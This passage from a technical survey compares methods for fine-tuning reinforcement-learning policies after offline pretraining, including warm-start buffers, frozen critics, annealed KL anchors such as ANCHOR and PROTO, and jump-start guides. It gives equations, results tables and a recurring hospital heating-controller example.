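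To test this, Zhou and colleagues filled the buffer with random actions instead. On two kitchen tasks this was hardly better than starting with an empty buffer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the benefit. They also tried 5,000 transitions drawn at random from the offline dataset. These worked about as well as a real warmup on the Adroit tasks, slightly worse on the kitchen tasks and much worse in the mazes, where many recorded routes have nothing to do with the current goal. The warmup seems to help because it gives the critic examples of what a competent policy does in the situations the agent is about to face.

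A warmup of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability or a lower final score, but lengthening it to 20,000 steps slowed improvement on kitchen-mixed.

The pretrained critic sped up learning in the mazes, where the dataset covers a wide range of states and actions, but did not clearly help where the data were narrower. The pretrained policy was crucial in the kitchen. Replacing SAC with Cal-QL, with the same start and warmup, made learning much slower, which again suggests that the penalty is the main cause of the slowdown.

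WSRL depends on successful pretraining. On the Adroit ball task, where Cal-QL's offline success was near zero, WSRL never learned. In 2023 tests by Nakamoto and colleagues, who kept the offline data, Cal-QL mastered the same task after a similarly poor start. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a dataset can contain successes that a failed policy cannot reproduce. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* generalizes this and recommends preserving whichever is stronger, the policy or the dataset.

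### A test on a real robot

Zhou and colleagues also had a robot arm insert a block with pegs into a frame, using two wrist cameras and a reward only for success. The offline dataset was small, with about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality saved from an earlier training run with human help. Cal-QL's pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of WSRL's warmup and 7 minutes of learning, the robot succeeded in all 20.

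For comparison, they ran SERL, a robot-learning system based on RLPD, with the same dataset in its buffer. After 50 minutes it succeeded in none of 20 trials. The arm often drifted to unfamiliar positions and stopped, or hovered without inserting the block.

This is good evidence that pretraining can save time on a real machine. SERL might still succeed with more time, since the same researchers found that it needs over an hour to solve the task without human help. They report only one result per method, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. They also give success rates only before and after fine-tuning, which would not reveal a dip during the seven minutes of learning.

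### The dip that remains

Zhou and colleagues measured WSRL's performance every 2,000 steps on six simulated tasks and found that it fell soon after the warmup ended, then recovered quickly.

Cho and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in 2026. They varied the length of the warmup on four tasks, and no length reliably prevented an early collapse. They also ran WSRL with its standard warmup on six tasks, with five runs each. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of PORL, the policy-only method of Xiao and colleagues. The drop is the largest decrease within the first 100,000 steps, and the final score is from step 400,000.

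| Task | WSRL start | WSRL drop | WSRL final | PORL start | PORL drop | PORL final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 24 | 7 | 68 | 39 | 39 | 90 |
| AntMaze, large maze, play data | 29 | 20 | 95 | 37 | 37 | 47 |
| FrankaKitchen, partial data | 73 | 68 | 93 | 70 | 70 | 91 |
| FrankaKitchen, mixed data | 47 | 42 | 72 | 49 | 48 | 88 |
| Adroit door | 31 | 31 | 80 | 24 | 24 | 60 |
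| Adroit pen | 66 | 52 | 97 | 74 | 66 | 99 |
| Average | 45 | 37 | 84 | 49 | 47 | 79 |

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Their tasks overlap heavily, so the choice of task explains little of the disagreement, which comes mainly from what they measured. Zhou and colleagues count WSRL as a success if the agent recovers quickly and ends up better than before, which it did on every task in the table. Cho and colleagues recorded the agent's lowest performance along the way. On kitchen-partial, WSRL fell from 73 percent to about 5 before it reached 93. By Cho and colleagues' measure that drop is a collapse, even though WSRL met Zhou and colleagues' standard for success.

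Tuning may account for part of the gap. Cho and colleagues used WSRL's published settings with a doubled batch size, but for their own method, ANCHOR, they picked the best of up to 18 combinations of settings for each task. ANCHOR's tuning doesn't affect WSRL's own drop, however, and Zhou and colleagues also saw a drop with their original settings, which confirms that it is real.

Their runs also suggest that a warmup does little by itself. CQL and Cal-QL had the same warmup in this comparison, and their average drops were about as large as WSRL's. WSRL had a clearer advantage in its final score, which was 84, against 62 for CQL and 69 for Cal-QL. In the hospital, WSRL would therefore probably produce a good controller in the end, but it might run the building badly for a time first.

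### Starting from the policy alone

PORL discards the critic as well as the data. Xiao and colleagues arrived at it through an experiment on HalfCheetah, in which they fine-tuned one Cal-QL policy, which scored 48, with four different critics. One was Cal-QL's own, and the other three came from an ordinary SAC run, taken when SAC's policy scored 12, 42 and 52. All three SAC critics led to faster improvement and a higher final score than Cal-QL's critic. The weakest caused the score to drop at first because it didn't match the policy, but the agent soon recovered. Cal-QL's critic still undervalued actions outside the offline data after 500,000 online steps.

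A real application has no SAC run to take a critic from, so PORL trains new critics. The pretrained policy controls the agent for a set number of steps but takes a random action with a small probability, such as 0.1. During these steps, PORL trains ten randomly initialized critics, with 16 updates per step, and leaves the policy unchanged. SAC then trains both the policy and the critics. The random actions give the critics data on alternatives to the policy's choices, and helped most when the policy's behavior was narrow.

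With no preparatory phase, the agent failed completely on the harder tasks. With 5,000 steps it did better but still fell short, and Xiao and colleagues advise using more for complex tasks. In the hospital, 5,000 steps would take three and a half days, and choosing boiler and fan settings at random in a tenth of them would add up to more than eight hours of random settings. A WSRL warmup doesn't require these random settings.

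PORL can fine-tune a policy trained by plain imitation, which starts without a critic. It reached the best success rates on three robot tasks with such policies, after an initial drop. Xiao and colleagues found that more critic updates made such drops smaller but didn't remove them. Adding an imitation term removed the drop but risked a lower final score.

The table shows that discarding the pretrained critic can hurt performance. PORL, which discards it, lost all of its initial skill in both mazes, whereas WSRL, which keeps it, retained some. The pretrained critic also helped WSRL most on these tasks in the original WSRL ablation. In the kitchen, where the critic had made little difference, both methods lost nearly all of their initial skill.

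Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, also found little use for a pretrained critic. On six robot-arm tasks, agents that started with a pretrained critic ended up no better than agents that started with a random one, and sometimes worse. Their explanation is that offline training teaches the critic the value of the pretrained policy's actions, while fine-tuning needs the values of a better policy's actions. However, their agents drew half of each batch from old data and learned from at most 100 demonstrations per task. So the result doesn't show that a new critic is safe without the old data, or that a critic pretrained on broad data is useless.

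Their remedy is a more varied warmup, in which several policies trained on the same demonstrations each collect data before fine-tuning starts. Because the policies differ slightly, the data include several plausible actions in similar states for the critic to learn from. This raised performance by an average of 26 percent over ordinary critic pretraining, and five extra policies worked best. In a hospital, this would be a safer source of variety than random settings, provided all the policies were competent.

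The actor's training during a warmup can also matter. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also begins with a new critic, but trains the actor toward higher-valued actions during the warmup. The length of the warmup then made little difference. Without that training, a longer warmup led to worse fine-tuning, because the critic spent the time learning the low values of mediocre actions.

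### A frozen model in place of the data

Another option is to keep a model trained on the old data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SAMG*, keep a frozen copy of the offline critic, Q_off, and mix its estimates into the Bellman target:

$$y = r + \gamma\big[(1-p)\,Q(s',a') + p\,Q_{\text{off}}(s',a')\big]$$

The weight p depends on how familiar the current state and action are. Suppose they are familiar, so p is 0.8, and the controller receives a reward of −2. The frozen critic correctly values the next action at −10, but the online critic wrongly values it at −30. With γ at 0.9, the target is −2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (−10)) = −14.6. With the online critic alone, it would be −29. When the state and action are unfamiliar, p is zero and the target is the ordinary one, which uses only the online critic.

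To measure familiarity, SAMG trains a network to compress each recorded state and action into a short code from which it can predict the next state. It then checks how typical the code of a new transition is. The published formula computes the probability that a recorded code lies closer to the average than the new one does, which is near 0 for a typical transition and near 1 for an unusual one, so the intended weight is presumably one minus that probability. At regular intervals, SAMG also retrains the network on new transitions that the agent has mastered and replaces the frozen critic with the current one.

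Zhang and colleagues added this to several algorithms and fine-tuned for 200,000 steps on 18 datasets. IQL's average score rose from 65 to 79, with some of the largest gains in the mazes. CQL's rose from 69 to 84, but more than half of that gain came from the Adroit door and ball tasks, where ordinary CQL scored about zero. Nakamoto and colleagues got far better results with CQL on both tasks, so Zhang and colleagues' baseline was probably weak.

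SAMG doesn't use the frozen critic in unfamiliar states, which is where the downward spiral begins, and its online critic starts with the same pessimistic values that cause trouble in other methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is limited when the offline data are very narrow. They report final scores and regret, but not the depth of any early drop in performance.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* keeps a model of the recorded actions instead. This *flow model* turns random noise into actions like those in the dataset for similar states. In the simplest version, the model generates several actions and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. During fine-tuning, the flow model stays frozen while the critic keeps learning, so the agent gets better at choosing among the actions the model generates.

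Continuing to train the flow model on new data, instead of freezing it, erased what it had learned. On a task of moving two cubes, the success rate after a million online steps was 85 percent with the model frozen from the start and 40 percent with continued training. On a task with a four-legged robot and a ball, the rates were 71 and 19 percent. A warmup of 25,000 steps kept the continuously trained agents from falling to near zero, but freezing the model still worked much better.

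Freezing didn't help when a simple bell-shaped distribution replaced the flow model. Such a distribution has a single peak, so if the hospital's staff sometimes heated a ward early and sometimes late, it would center on a time in between that nobody had chosen. A flow model can generate both the early and late times. But a frozen model of either kind mostly generates actions like those in the data.

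In the simulated tasks, the agent faces much the same problem in every episode, so a warmup can cover most of what it will need. A hospital's warmup in April would include no frosty nights, so WSRL and PORL would leave the controller at risk of forgetting how to handle frost. SAMG's frozen critic would not prevent this, because it only affects targets for transitions in the new data. A frozen flow model could still propose the old winter settings, but the critic choosing among them would have had no training on frost since the spring.

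## How fast should the pull toward the old policy be loosened?

A company that has to leave the hospital's logs behind can still keep a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and penalize the actor for moving away from it during fine-tuning. A strong penalty protects the old skill but also keeps the actor from learning anything much better. Most methods therefore start with a strong pull toward old behavior and weaken it later, though they differ in what they pull the actor toward and what causes the pull to weaken.

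### The price of moving away

In each state, the actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The KL divergence grows as the new policy favors actions that the old one rarely took. The weight β is the price of each unit of divergence. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) describes this penalty as the standard remedy and gives the policy that solves the problem exactly:

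$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)},$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the old policy cools a ward slowly at night with probability 0.9 and quickly with probability 0.1, and the critic's estimates for these actions are 1.0 and 1.5. When β is 1, the numerators are 0.9 × e^1.0 ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e^1.5 ≈ 0.45, so the new probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.15. When β is 0.1, the exponents are 10 and 15, and the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.94.

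The table shows the average return if the critic is right, and if the 1.5 is an error and quick cooling really returns 0.

| Policy | Slow | Quick | Return if 1.5 is right | Return if it is really 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.06 |

The heavy weight limits the loss to 0.05 if the critic is wrong, but it also limits the gain to 0.03 if the critic is right. With the light weight, the policy could lose 0.84 or gain 0.42.

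Even under the heavy weight, the controller tries quick cooling about once in every six or seven visits, and each trial provides data for correcting the critic's estimate. Starting with a heavy weight and lowering it later should therefore let the agent test the critic's worst errors, with little harm, before the actor is free to follow the critic.

The same β can constrain the policy more in one task than in another, because only the ratio Q/β matters. If all rewards were ten times larger, a β of 1 would have the same effect as a β of 0.1 with the original rewards. Implementations of TD3+BC therefore divide the critic's values by their average magnitude.

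### Removing the pull at once, or keeping it

The simplest choice is to drop the penalty when the agent goes online. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) does this with policies pretrained by TD3+BC, because the penalty may hinder adaptation.

Zhao and colleagues, also using TD3+BC, compared keeping the imitation penalty at its offline weight of 0.4 with removing it online. Keeping it prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Removing it worked well for a Hopper policy pretrained on random movements, which had little skill to lose, but policies pretrained on medium and medium-expert data collapsed immediately. The best weight depended on the task. It was higher when the data were narrow or the policy was already close to expert level, and lower when the data were broad or the policy still had much to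 learn.

Another option is to loosen the pull once, when online training starts, without removing it. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) caps the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. In a giant version of AntMaze, keeping the offline cap of 0.5 made online improvement slow. Raising the cap to 3.0 quickly brought the success rate to about 98 percent, while raising it to 4.0 made the results much more variable.

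A cap has a clear advantage over a penalty because it limits how far the critic's errors can move the policy. In the ward example, a cap of 0.5 would let the probability of quick cooling rise to about one half, whether the critic's estimate of its value was 1.5 or 150. With a fixed penalty weight, a larger error moves the policy further.

### Loosening by the clock

Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, lower the weight a little at every step. They start with an empty buffer, let the pretrained policy collect 5,000 transitions, and then multiply the weight after each of N further steps by

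$$\kappa = \exp\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\log\tfrac{\beta_{\text{end}}}{\beta_{\text{start}}}\Big].$$

With a start of 0.4, an end of 0.2 and N = 245,000, the weight is about 0.28 halfway through.

They reason that a critic first becomes accurate for actions close to the data and may then generalize to actions further away, so a weight that would have been too low at the start becomes safe later. To test this offline as well, they froze the critic after ordinary pretraining and trained the actor for another 250,000 updates, with a fifth of the original weight on most datasets. The score on the medium Hopper dataset rose from 57 to 100 without any new data. So part of the offline constraint can be unnecessary even before the agent goes online, although the result was sensitive to how far they lowered the weight, especially on medium-expert data.

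In Beeson and Montana's experiments, online fine-tuning raised the average score over twelve datasets of running robots from 83 to 100. Severe drops in performance were rare, except on the medium-expert Hopper dataset, where performance took almost the whole run to stabilize. They say the remaining drops may be unacceptable in high-risk settings. They tested only tasks with frequent rewards.

Their penalty also works differently online. Because the buffer contains only new transitions, the penalty pulls the actor toward its own recent actions instead of the old policy's. This slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. *Freeze, Don't Clone* studies the case where a behavior penalty remains after the data that defined it are gone. The weaker restraint may have been enough for the running robots because they get a reward at every step, so the critic quickly learns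 when a change was bad.

### Loosening by results

Zhao and colleagues adjust the weight after every episode, according to how well the agent is doing:

$$\Delta\beta = K_P\,(R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{target}}) + K_D\,\max(0,\; R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{current}})$$

R_current is the return of the latest episode, R_avg is a moving average of recent returns, and R_target is the return the agent should reach. Returns are scaled so that an expert's is 1, and R_target is 1.05. The method keeps β between 0 and 0.4.

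For illustration, suppose K_P = 0.01, K_D = 0.1, and an agent's returns average 0.65. If the latest episode returns 0.65, the weight changes by 0.01 × (0.65 − 1.05) = −0.004. If it returns only 0.25, the second term adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the weight rises by 0.036. The weight therefore falls slowly while performance is steady but below target, and rises sharply after a bad episode.

They combined this rule with an ensemble of ten critics and fine-tuned for 250,000 steps on twelve datasets of running robots, with five runs each. The pretrained policies improved consistently, without a dramatic collapse even on the three medium-expert datasets. The rule did about as well as a weight chosen by hand for each dataset, though slightly worse on two of the twelve. On four Adroit tasks with expert data, the same agent collapsed immediately without the imitation penalty. Including the penalty prevented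 this, but the researchers had to multiply the initial weight and both gains by 20.

The rule needs a target return, but an expert's return is often unknown. Using the highest possible reward per step times the episode length worked about as well as the expert's return in most cases. However, this higher target made the weight fall faster, and training on the medium-expert Hopper dataset became less stable.

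For the hospital, returns are an ambiguous signal. A cold week raises energy use whatever the controller does, so the rule would tighten the pull needlessly. A mild week would lower energy use and hide the damage from a bad change. The rule also reacts only after a bad episode, when patients would already have been cold.

### An anchor that moves

A fixed reference policy becomes a burden if it was poor to begin with. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, therefore penalize the distance from the policy of the previous update:

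$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\Big]$$

The first reference, π₀, is the pretrained policy. In the ward example with β at 1, the probability of quick cooling rises to 0.15 after one update, 0.23 after two, 0.45 after four and 0.94 after ten. Ten updates at a weight of 1 end up exactly where one update at 0.1 does, because the values add up:

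$$\pi_k(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} Q_j(s,a)\Big)$$

Loosening the pull gradually leaves time to correct estimates. If trials lower the estimate for quick cooling from 1.5 to 0 after the third update, the probability of choosing it peaks at 0.33 and falls back to 0.06 two updates later.

The theory behind PROTO rests on this adding up. Let ε_j be the critic's error at update j and v a constant that bounds the values. After k updates, the distance from the optimal values is at most

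$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{v}{k+1}.$$

The first term contains the average of the errors, so positive and negative errors cancel. Without a penalty, the corresponding term contains the discounted sum of their sizes, Σ γ^(k−j)‖ε_j‖. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1 and γ is 0.9, the average approaches zero while the sum approaches 10. Restricting the policy to a fixed set leaves a permanent gap from optimal performance unless the set includes an optimal policy.

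The argument is weaker for a critic that comes from offline training, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the errors share. Such a critic's errors often go in the same direction, since pessimism lowers many values at once and the actor is trained toward actions the critic overestimates.

PROTO uses a slow-moving average of past policies as its reference and lowers β linearly to zero. Li, Hu and colleagues compared it with a variant called Frozen, which keeps the pretrained policy as its reference and lowers β in the same way. PROTO performed better overall. In the mazes, success rates were similar, but PROTO's agents reached the goal in fewer steps. PROTO also improved policies pretrained by plain imitation, and it worked with TD3 as well as SAC.

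### Small steps on fresh data

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a standard online algorithm that limits each update without a separate penalty. Lei, He and colleagues (2023), in *Uni-O4*, use its objective both offline and online:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A(s,a),\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A(s,a)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

A(s, a) is the advantage of the action, and ρ is the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip removes any benefit from pushing this ratio beyond the limits. With ε at 0.2, there is no benefit to raising the probability of quick cooling from 0.10 to more than 0.12 in one round. If each round stops at that limit, the probability takes nine rounds to exceed 0.5.

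Online, PPO is *on-policy*, so each round uses only data that the current policy has just collected. The actor learns from actions it has tried, so a critic's inflated value for an untried action cannot directly distort its updates. A single misleading batch can still harm the policy, but the next batch comes from the changed policy and shows the effect of the change.

Uni-O4 trains four policies offline to imitate different behaviors in the data, then improves them with the clipped objective. It replaces the reference policy only when a test in a learned model of the environment predicts an improvement. These predictions were correct about 80 percent of the time. Uni-O4 then runs ordinary PPO online, starting from one of these policies and the offline value function.

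On locomotion and Adroit hand tasks, Uni-O4 improved steadily over a million online steps. CQL, IQL and AWAC were stable but improved slowly. Lee and colleagues' ensemble method did well on the locomotion tasks but not on the harder hand tasks, and it took 18 hours of computing, compared with 30 minutes for Uni-O4. Uni-O4's advantage may come partly from better starting policies, since its offline scores were also higher on most tasks.

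Lei and colleagues also trained a real four-legged robot, whose initial policy came from a simulator, to run on a latex mattress. At first it fell over. After offline training on 180,000 steps of real data, it could run slowly but crashed at high speed. After a further 100,000 steps of online learning, it reached 1.62 meters per second.

A robot that acts many times a second quickly completes 100,000 steps, but the hospital's controller would need ten weeks, and almost two years for the million steps in the simulations. On-policy learning makes poor use of scarce experience because it discards each batch after a few updates.

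### ANCHOR

Cho and colleagues designed ANCHOR for fine-tuning without the offline data. It pulls the actor toward one frozen copy of the pretrained policy, and the weight falls in a straight line:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\,\max\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T_{KL}},\; 0\Big)$$

After a warmup of 5,000 steps, β falls linearly to zero over T_KL steps, and the actor then trains as in ordinary SAC. Behavior changes less evenly than β. In the ward example, with a β₀ of 1 and unchanged values, the probability of quick cooling is 0.15 at the start, 0.23 halfway through the schedule, 0.45 after three quarters and 0.94 after nine tenths. Most of the change comes near the end, when the critic has had the most time to correct its errors.

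ANCHOR can also keep a small part of CQL's penalty on the critic. It did so only on the two kitchen tasks, at a fifth of the offline weight. On the other four tasks, a weight of zero worked best.

#### The regret bound

The theory divides training into T₁ anchored steps and T₂ free ones. Let Δ_off be the gap in return between the best policy and the pretrained one, and let δ_t be a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the pretrained policy at step t. Then

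$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \;\le\; T_1\,\Delta_{\text{off}} \;+\; \frac{A_{\max}\,C}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t/2} \;+\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{base}}(T_2).$$

The first term is the return lost by staying with the old policy. If return is the success rate, a pretrained policy that succeeds 70 percent of the time loses 0.3 per anchored step, and one that always fails loses 1. The second term is the possible harm from moving away from that policy during the anchored phase. A_max is the largest advantage an action can have, and C measures how much changing the agent's actions changes the states it visits. The third term is the regret of the ordinary online algorithm after the anchor is gone.

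A companion result is that the critic's average error on the current policy's states and actions exceeds its average error on the pretrained policy's by at most a constant times √δ_t. This bound holds even if the critic is inaccurate to begin with.

Both results assume that the constant C exists, which means a small change in actions must not lead to very different states. This is doubtful in a task as sensitive as the Adroit pen. The results also assume a hard limit on divergence in the states the pretrained policy visits, while the algorithm applies a soft penalty in the states it has recently stored. Cho and colleagues present the analysis as an interpretation, not a guarantee of convergence.

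The bound also can't determine the best length of the anchored phase. Longer anchoring gives the critic more time to improve, which should lower regret in the free phase. But the bound takes that regret as given, so it leaves out this benefit.

#### Results on six tasks

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned for 400,000 steps with five runs per task. The table gives success rates and drops in percentage points. The last column shows the early drop of WSRL, Zhou and colleagues' warm-start method, for comparison.

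| Task | Steps with anchor | Start | Drop in first 100K | Drop in all 400K | Final | WSRL drop in first 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 80K | 33 | 10 | 12 | 97 | 7 |
| AntMaze, large maze, play data | 80K | 29 | 11 | 11 | 96 | 20 |
| FrankaKitchen, partial data | 160K | 70 | 6 | 15 | 100 | 68 |
| FrankaKitchen, mixed data | 160K | 47 | 3 | 22 | 81 | 42 |
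| Adroit door | 40K | 26 | 26 | 26 | 100 | 31 |
| Adroit pen | 80K | 69 | 14 | 14 | 100 | 52 |
| Average | | 46 | 12 | 17 | 96 | 37 |

ANCHOR had the smallest average drop and the highest average final score of the methods tested. WSRL had the second-highest average final score, at 84. Across the six tasks, a single ANCHOR run had an estimated 71 percent chance of a higher final score than a single WSRL run and an estimated 77 percent chance of a smaller early drop.

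The kitchen results look less impressive over the whole run. The anchor lasted 160,000 steps on those tasks, so it was still active when the 100,000-step window ended. On kitchen-mixed, the drop was 3 points in that window but 22 over the full 400,000 steps, so the anchor had evidently delayed part of the drop. The later drop was still only about half as large as WSRL's, and the policy had probably improved before it happened. On the door task, ANCHOR lost all of its initial 26 points, as did every other method.

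The hospital could not do ANCHOR's task-by-task tuning. In a small test, Cho and colleagues used the same initial weight for three tasks and varied only the length of the schedule. Extending it from 40,000 to 160,000 steps reduced the drop on the pen task from 35 to 18 points, but increased the drop in the maze from 5 to 12. With only two runs per setting, it is unclear whether the increase in the maze was real.

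#### Which parts matter

Cho and colleagues compared the annealed penalty with a fixed one and with none on three tasks. Without a penalty, performance collapsed early in all three. A fixed penalty kept early performance stable, but final performance was often lower, especially in the large maze and on kitchen-mixed, where the pretrained policies had the most to learn. Annealing gave the best combination of early stability and final performance.

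The anchor helped most when the pretrained policy was good. With weak starting policies on the pen and kitchen-mixed tasks, performance dropped by similar amounts with and without the anchor, since there was little performance to lose. Keeping CQL's full penalty on the critic led to the lowest final scores in the large maze and on kitchen-mixed. Removing the penalty gave strong final scores but a larger early drop on kitchen-mixed.

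Recorded actions make a less reliable anchor than a frozen policy. In another test, the actor imitated the offline data with an annealed weight, and the critic trained only on new data. With an initial weight of 10, the early drop was 11 points on kitchen-partial and 15 on the pen task, close to ANCHOR's drops. In the large maze, the drop was 31 points, compared with 11 for ANCHOR, probably because many of the recorded routes lead away from the goal. With an initial weight of 1, the drops on the kitchen and pen tasks were above 60 points.

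The anchor may work by keeping the agent in states where its critic is reliable. A separate measurement used a network trained to recognize states that were unusual for the offline data. On kitchen-mixed, such states made up 44 percent of the agent's early experience with the anchor and 77 percent when it imitated recorded actions instead. Performance dropped by 3 points with the anchor and 58 with imitation. On the door task, about 95 percent of early states were unusual under either method, and the anchor made no difference. These results fit that explanation of the anchor but don't prove it, because a failing policy also ends up in unusual states.

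ANCHOR's actor penalty closely resembles Frozen, the variant that did worse than PROTO in 2023. When Cho and colleagues adapted PROTO to their setting, how the two methods compared depended on the task. They were about equal in the large maze, where PROTO finished at 97 with a drop of 7 points and ANCHOR finished at 96 with a drop of 11. On the pen task, PROTO dropped by 46 points and ANCHOR by 14. A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but moves with it even when performance declines, whereas a fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back toward the old one. The 2023 comparison looked mainly at final performance and kept the offline data, so the problem a fixed anchor solves counted for less.

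The penalty can be added to other algorithms, with mixed results. With IQL, it reduced the early drop but did not improve the final score. Flow models don't give usable action probabilities, so Cho and colleagues penalized the distance between the old and new actions instead. On a maze task with a simulated humanoid, this raised the final success rate from 25 to 92 percent and cut the early drop from 71 to 19 points. On two other tasks, the final score did not change.

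#### Where it fails

The pretrained policies almost never succeeded on a kitchen task with only complete demonstrations or on the Adroit ball task. Since there was nothing to preserve, Cho and colleagues set β₀ to zero, which turned ANCHOR into almost ordinary SAC. ANCHOR then did about as well as WSRL and PORL on the kitchen task, but every method stayed near zero on the ball task.

The agent failed differently in the largest maze. It finished below its starting score even though the researchers kept the anchor for all 400,000 steps. Only Cal-QL improved meaningfully on its pretrained policy. Keeping both the anchor and the full critic penalty at constant strength gave better scores during training but no significant improvement by the end. An anchor can keep an agent from drifting away from its old policy, but an agent that rarely reaches the goal also needs a way to find better routes.

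### A different pull for each state

One weight for the whole policy is crude. By June, the hospital's controller has plenty of experience with warm nights and none with frost.

Two methods learn during offline training how strong the pull should be in each state. *Train Once, Get a Family* (2023) trains a family of policies, from cautious to bold, and a second network that picks one for each state. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) trains a network that outputs a weight for each state, with lower weights where the critic is reliable. During online training, the method freezes this network and scales its outputs down linearly on a fixed schedule, so the differences between states still reflect the offline data.

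*State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPA, a method that decides during fine-tuning whether to apply the pull in each state. SPA compares the critic's value for the current policy's action with its value for a reference policy's action. The reference is the pretrained policy in old states and the best policy so far in new ones. If the current policy's action rates at least as high, SPA treats the state as mastered and pulls the actor toward the recorded action. Otherwise it removes the pull so that the actor can improve quickly.

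Overestimating an action's value could make a state look mastered when it isn't. SPA therefore also requires that value to be at least as high as a separate estimate of the state's average value under the current policy.

SPA kept the offline data and fine-tuned for 300,000 steps on running robots. It raised the Hopper score from 60 to 111 on medium data and from 9 to 98 on random data. The best of the five other offline-to-online methods reached 40 on the same random data. But on random Walker2d data, SPA's score fell from 4 to nearly zero.

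SPA uses the critic to decide where the actor should follow the critic. If the critic undervalues a good action, as pessimistic critics do, SPA removes the pull toward the old policy in that state, and the actor moves to whatever action the critic rates highest, which the critic may also have misjudged. SPA was tested on locomotion tasks and simple two-dimensional mazes, so it is unclear how well it would work on the kitchen tasks, where the early collapse is worst.

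### What should trigger the loosening

Each of these triggers has a weakness. A time-based schedule loosens the pull whether or not the critic has improved. Returns show damage only after it has happened. A cap on divergence limits how far the policy moves, but even a small change can make the policy worse. Critic values are available at every step, but in Cho and colleagues' experiments, the number of apparent critic errors did not reliably predict a collapse.

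Cho and colleagues suggest that future schedules could respond to uncertainty, the critic's reliability or the policy's measured drift. Reliability seems the most relevant, since a weak pull toward the old policy is dangerous only when the critic is wrong. During a warmup, before any update, an algorithm could compare the critic's values with the pretrained policy's returns, as Wang and colleagues did. But that check covers only the old policy's actions, and loosening the pull leads the policy to take others.

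A partly anchored policy can avoid this problem. At a weight of 1, the controller in the example chooses quick cooling 15 percent of the time. A rule could lower the weight slightly, then lower it again once the critic's predictions for the newly tried actions match the outcomes. None of the methods above works this way, and noisy returns could mean a long wait between reductions.

The seasons make the problem harder. An anchor that starts at the beginning of April and lasts 80,000 steps would end by the end of May. ANCHOR's penalty covers only states in the new data, so until then it would preserve the controller's old behavior on spring nights but not on frosty ones. Starting a new schedule at the first frost would help, but training could have changed the shared network's winter behavior by then. To protect that behavior through the summer, the penalty would have to include recorded frosty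 nights, which are in the logs the company left behind.

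## Can the old policy keep control while a new one learns?

Most of the methods so far train the same network that makes the decisions, so an update made in June can still damage how it runs the hospital in winter. An alternative is to freeze the pretrained policy, keep it running the building, and train a second policy beside it. The old policy then can't forget anything, because nothing updates it. The difficulty becomes deciding when the new policy gets control and for how long.

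### Jump-start reinforcement learning

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (JSRL; Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) splits each episode between two policies. A frozen *guide policy* acts for the first h steps, and the learner acts for the rest. At first, h covers the whole episode. It shrinks as the combined policy improves, until the learner controls every step.

Handing control gradually from a guide to a learner was meant to speed up exploration, not to smooth the transition. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time. An agent that guesses has one chance in 1,024 per attempt. If a guide makes the first nine choices correctly, the learner finds the tenth in about two attempts. The guide then makes only the first eight, and the learner, which already knows the tenth choice, finds the ninth in about two attempts.

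Uchendu and colleagues prove that simple random exploration can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With JSRL the number grows only polynomially, provided that

$$\sup_{s,t}\; \frac{d_t^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_t^{\pi_g}(s)} \le C,$$

where d is how often a policy visits state s at step t, π* is the best policy and π_g is the guide. The guide has to reach the states that the best policy would visit, but it may choose the wrong actions there. A hospital guide that never lets the building cool at night could fail this condition, because an efficient policy might need exactly those states.

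In their main experiments, IQL trained both the guide and the learner, and the learner started with random networks. The table shows some of the scores after a million online steps, each averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Recorded transitions | IQL | IQL with JSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze, diverse data | 100K | 16 | 82 |
| AntMaze, medium maze, diverse data | 1M | 92 | 93 |
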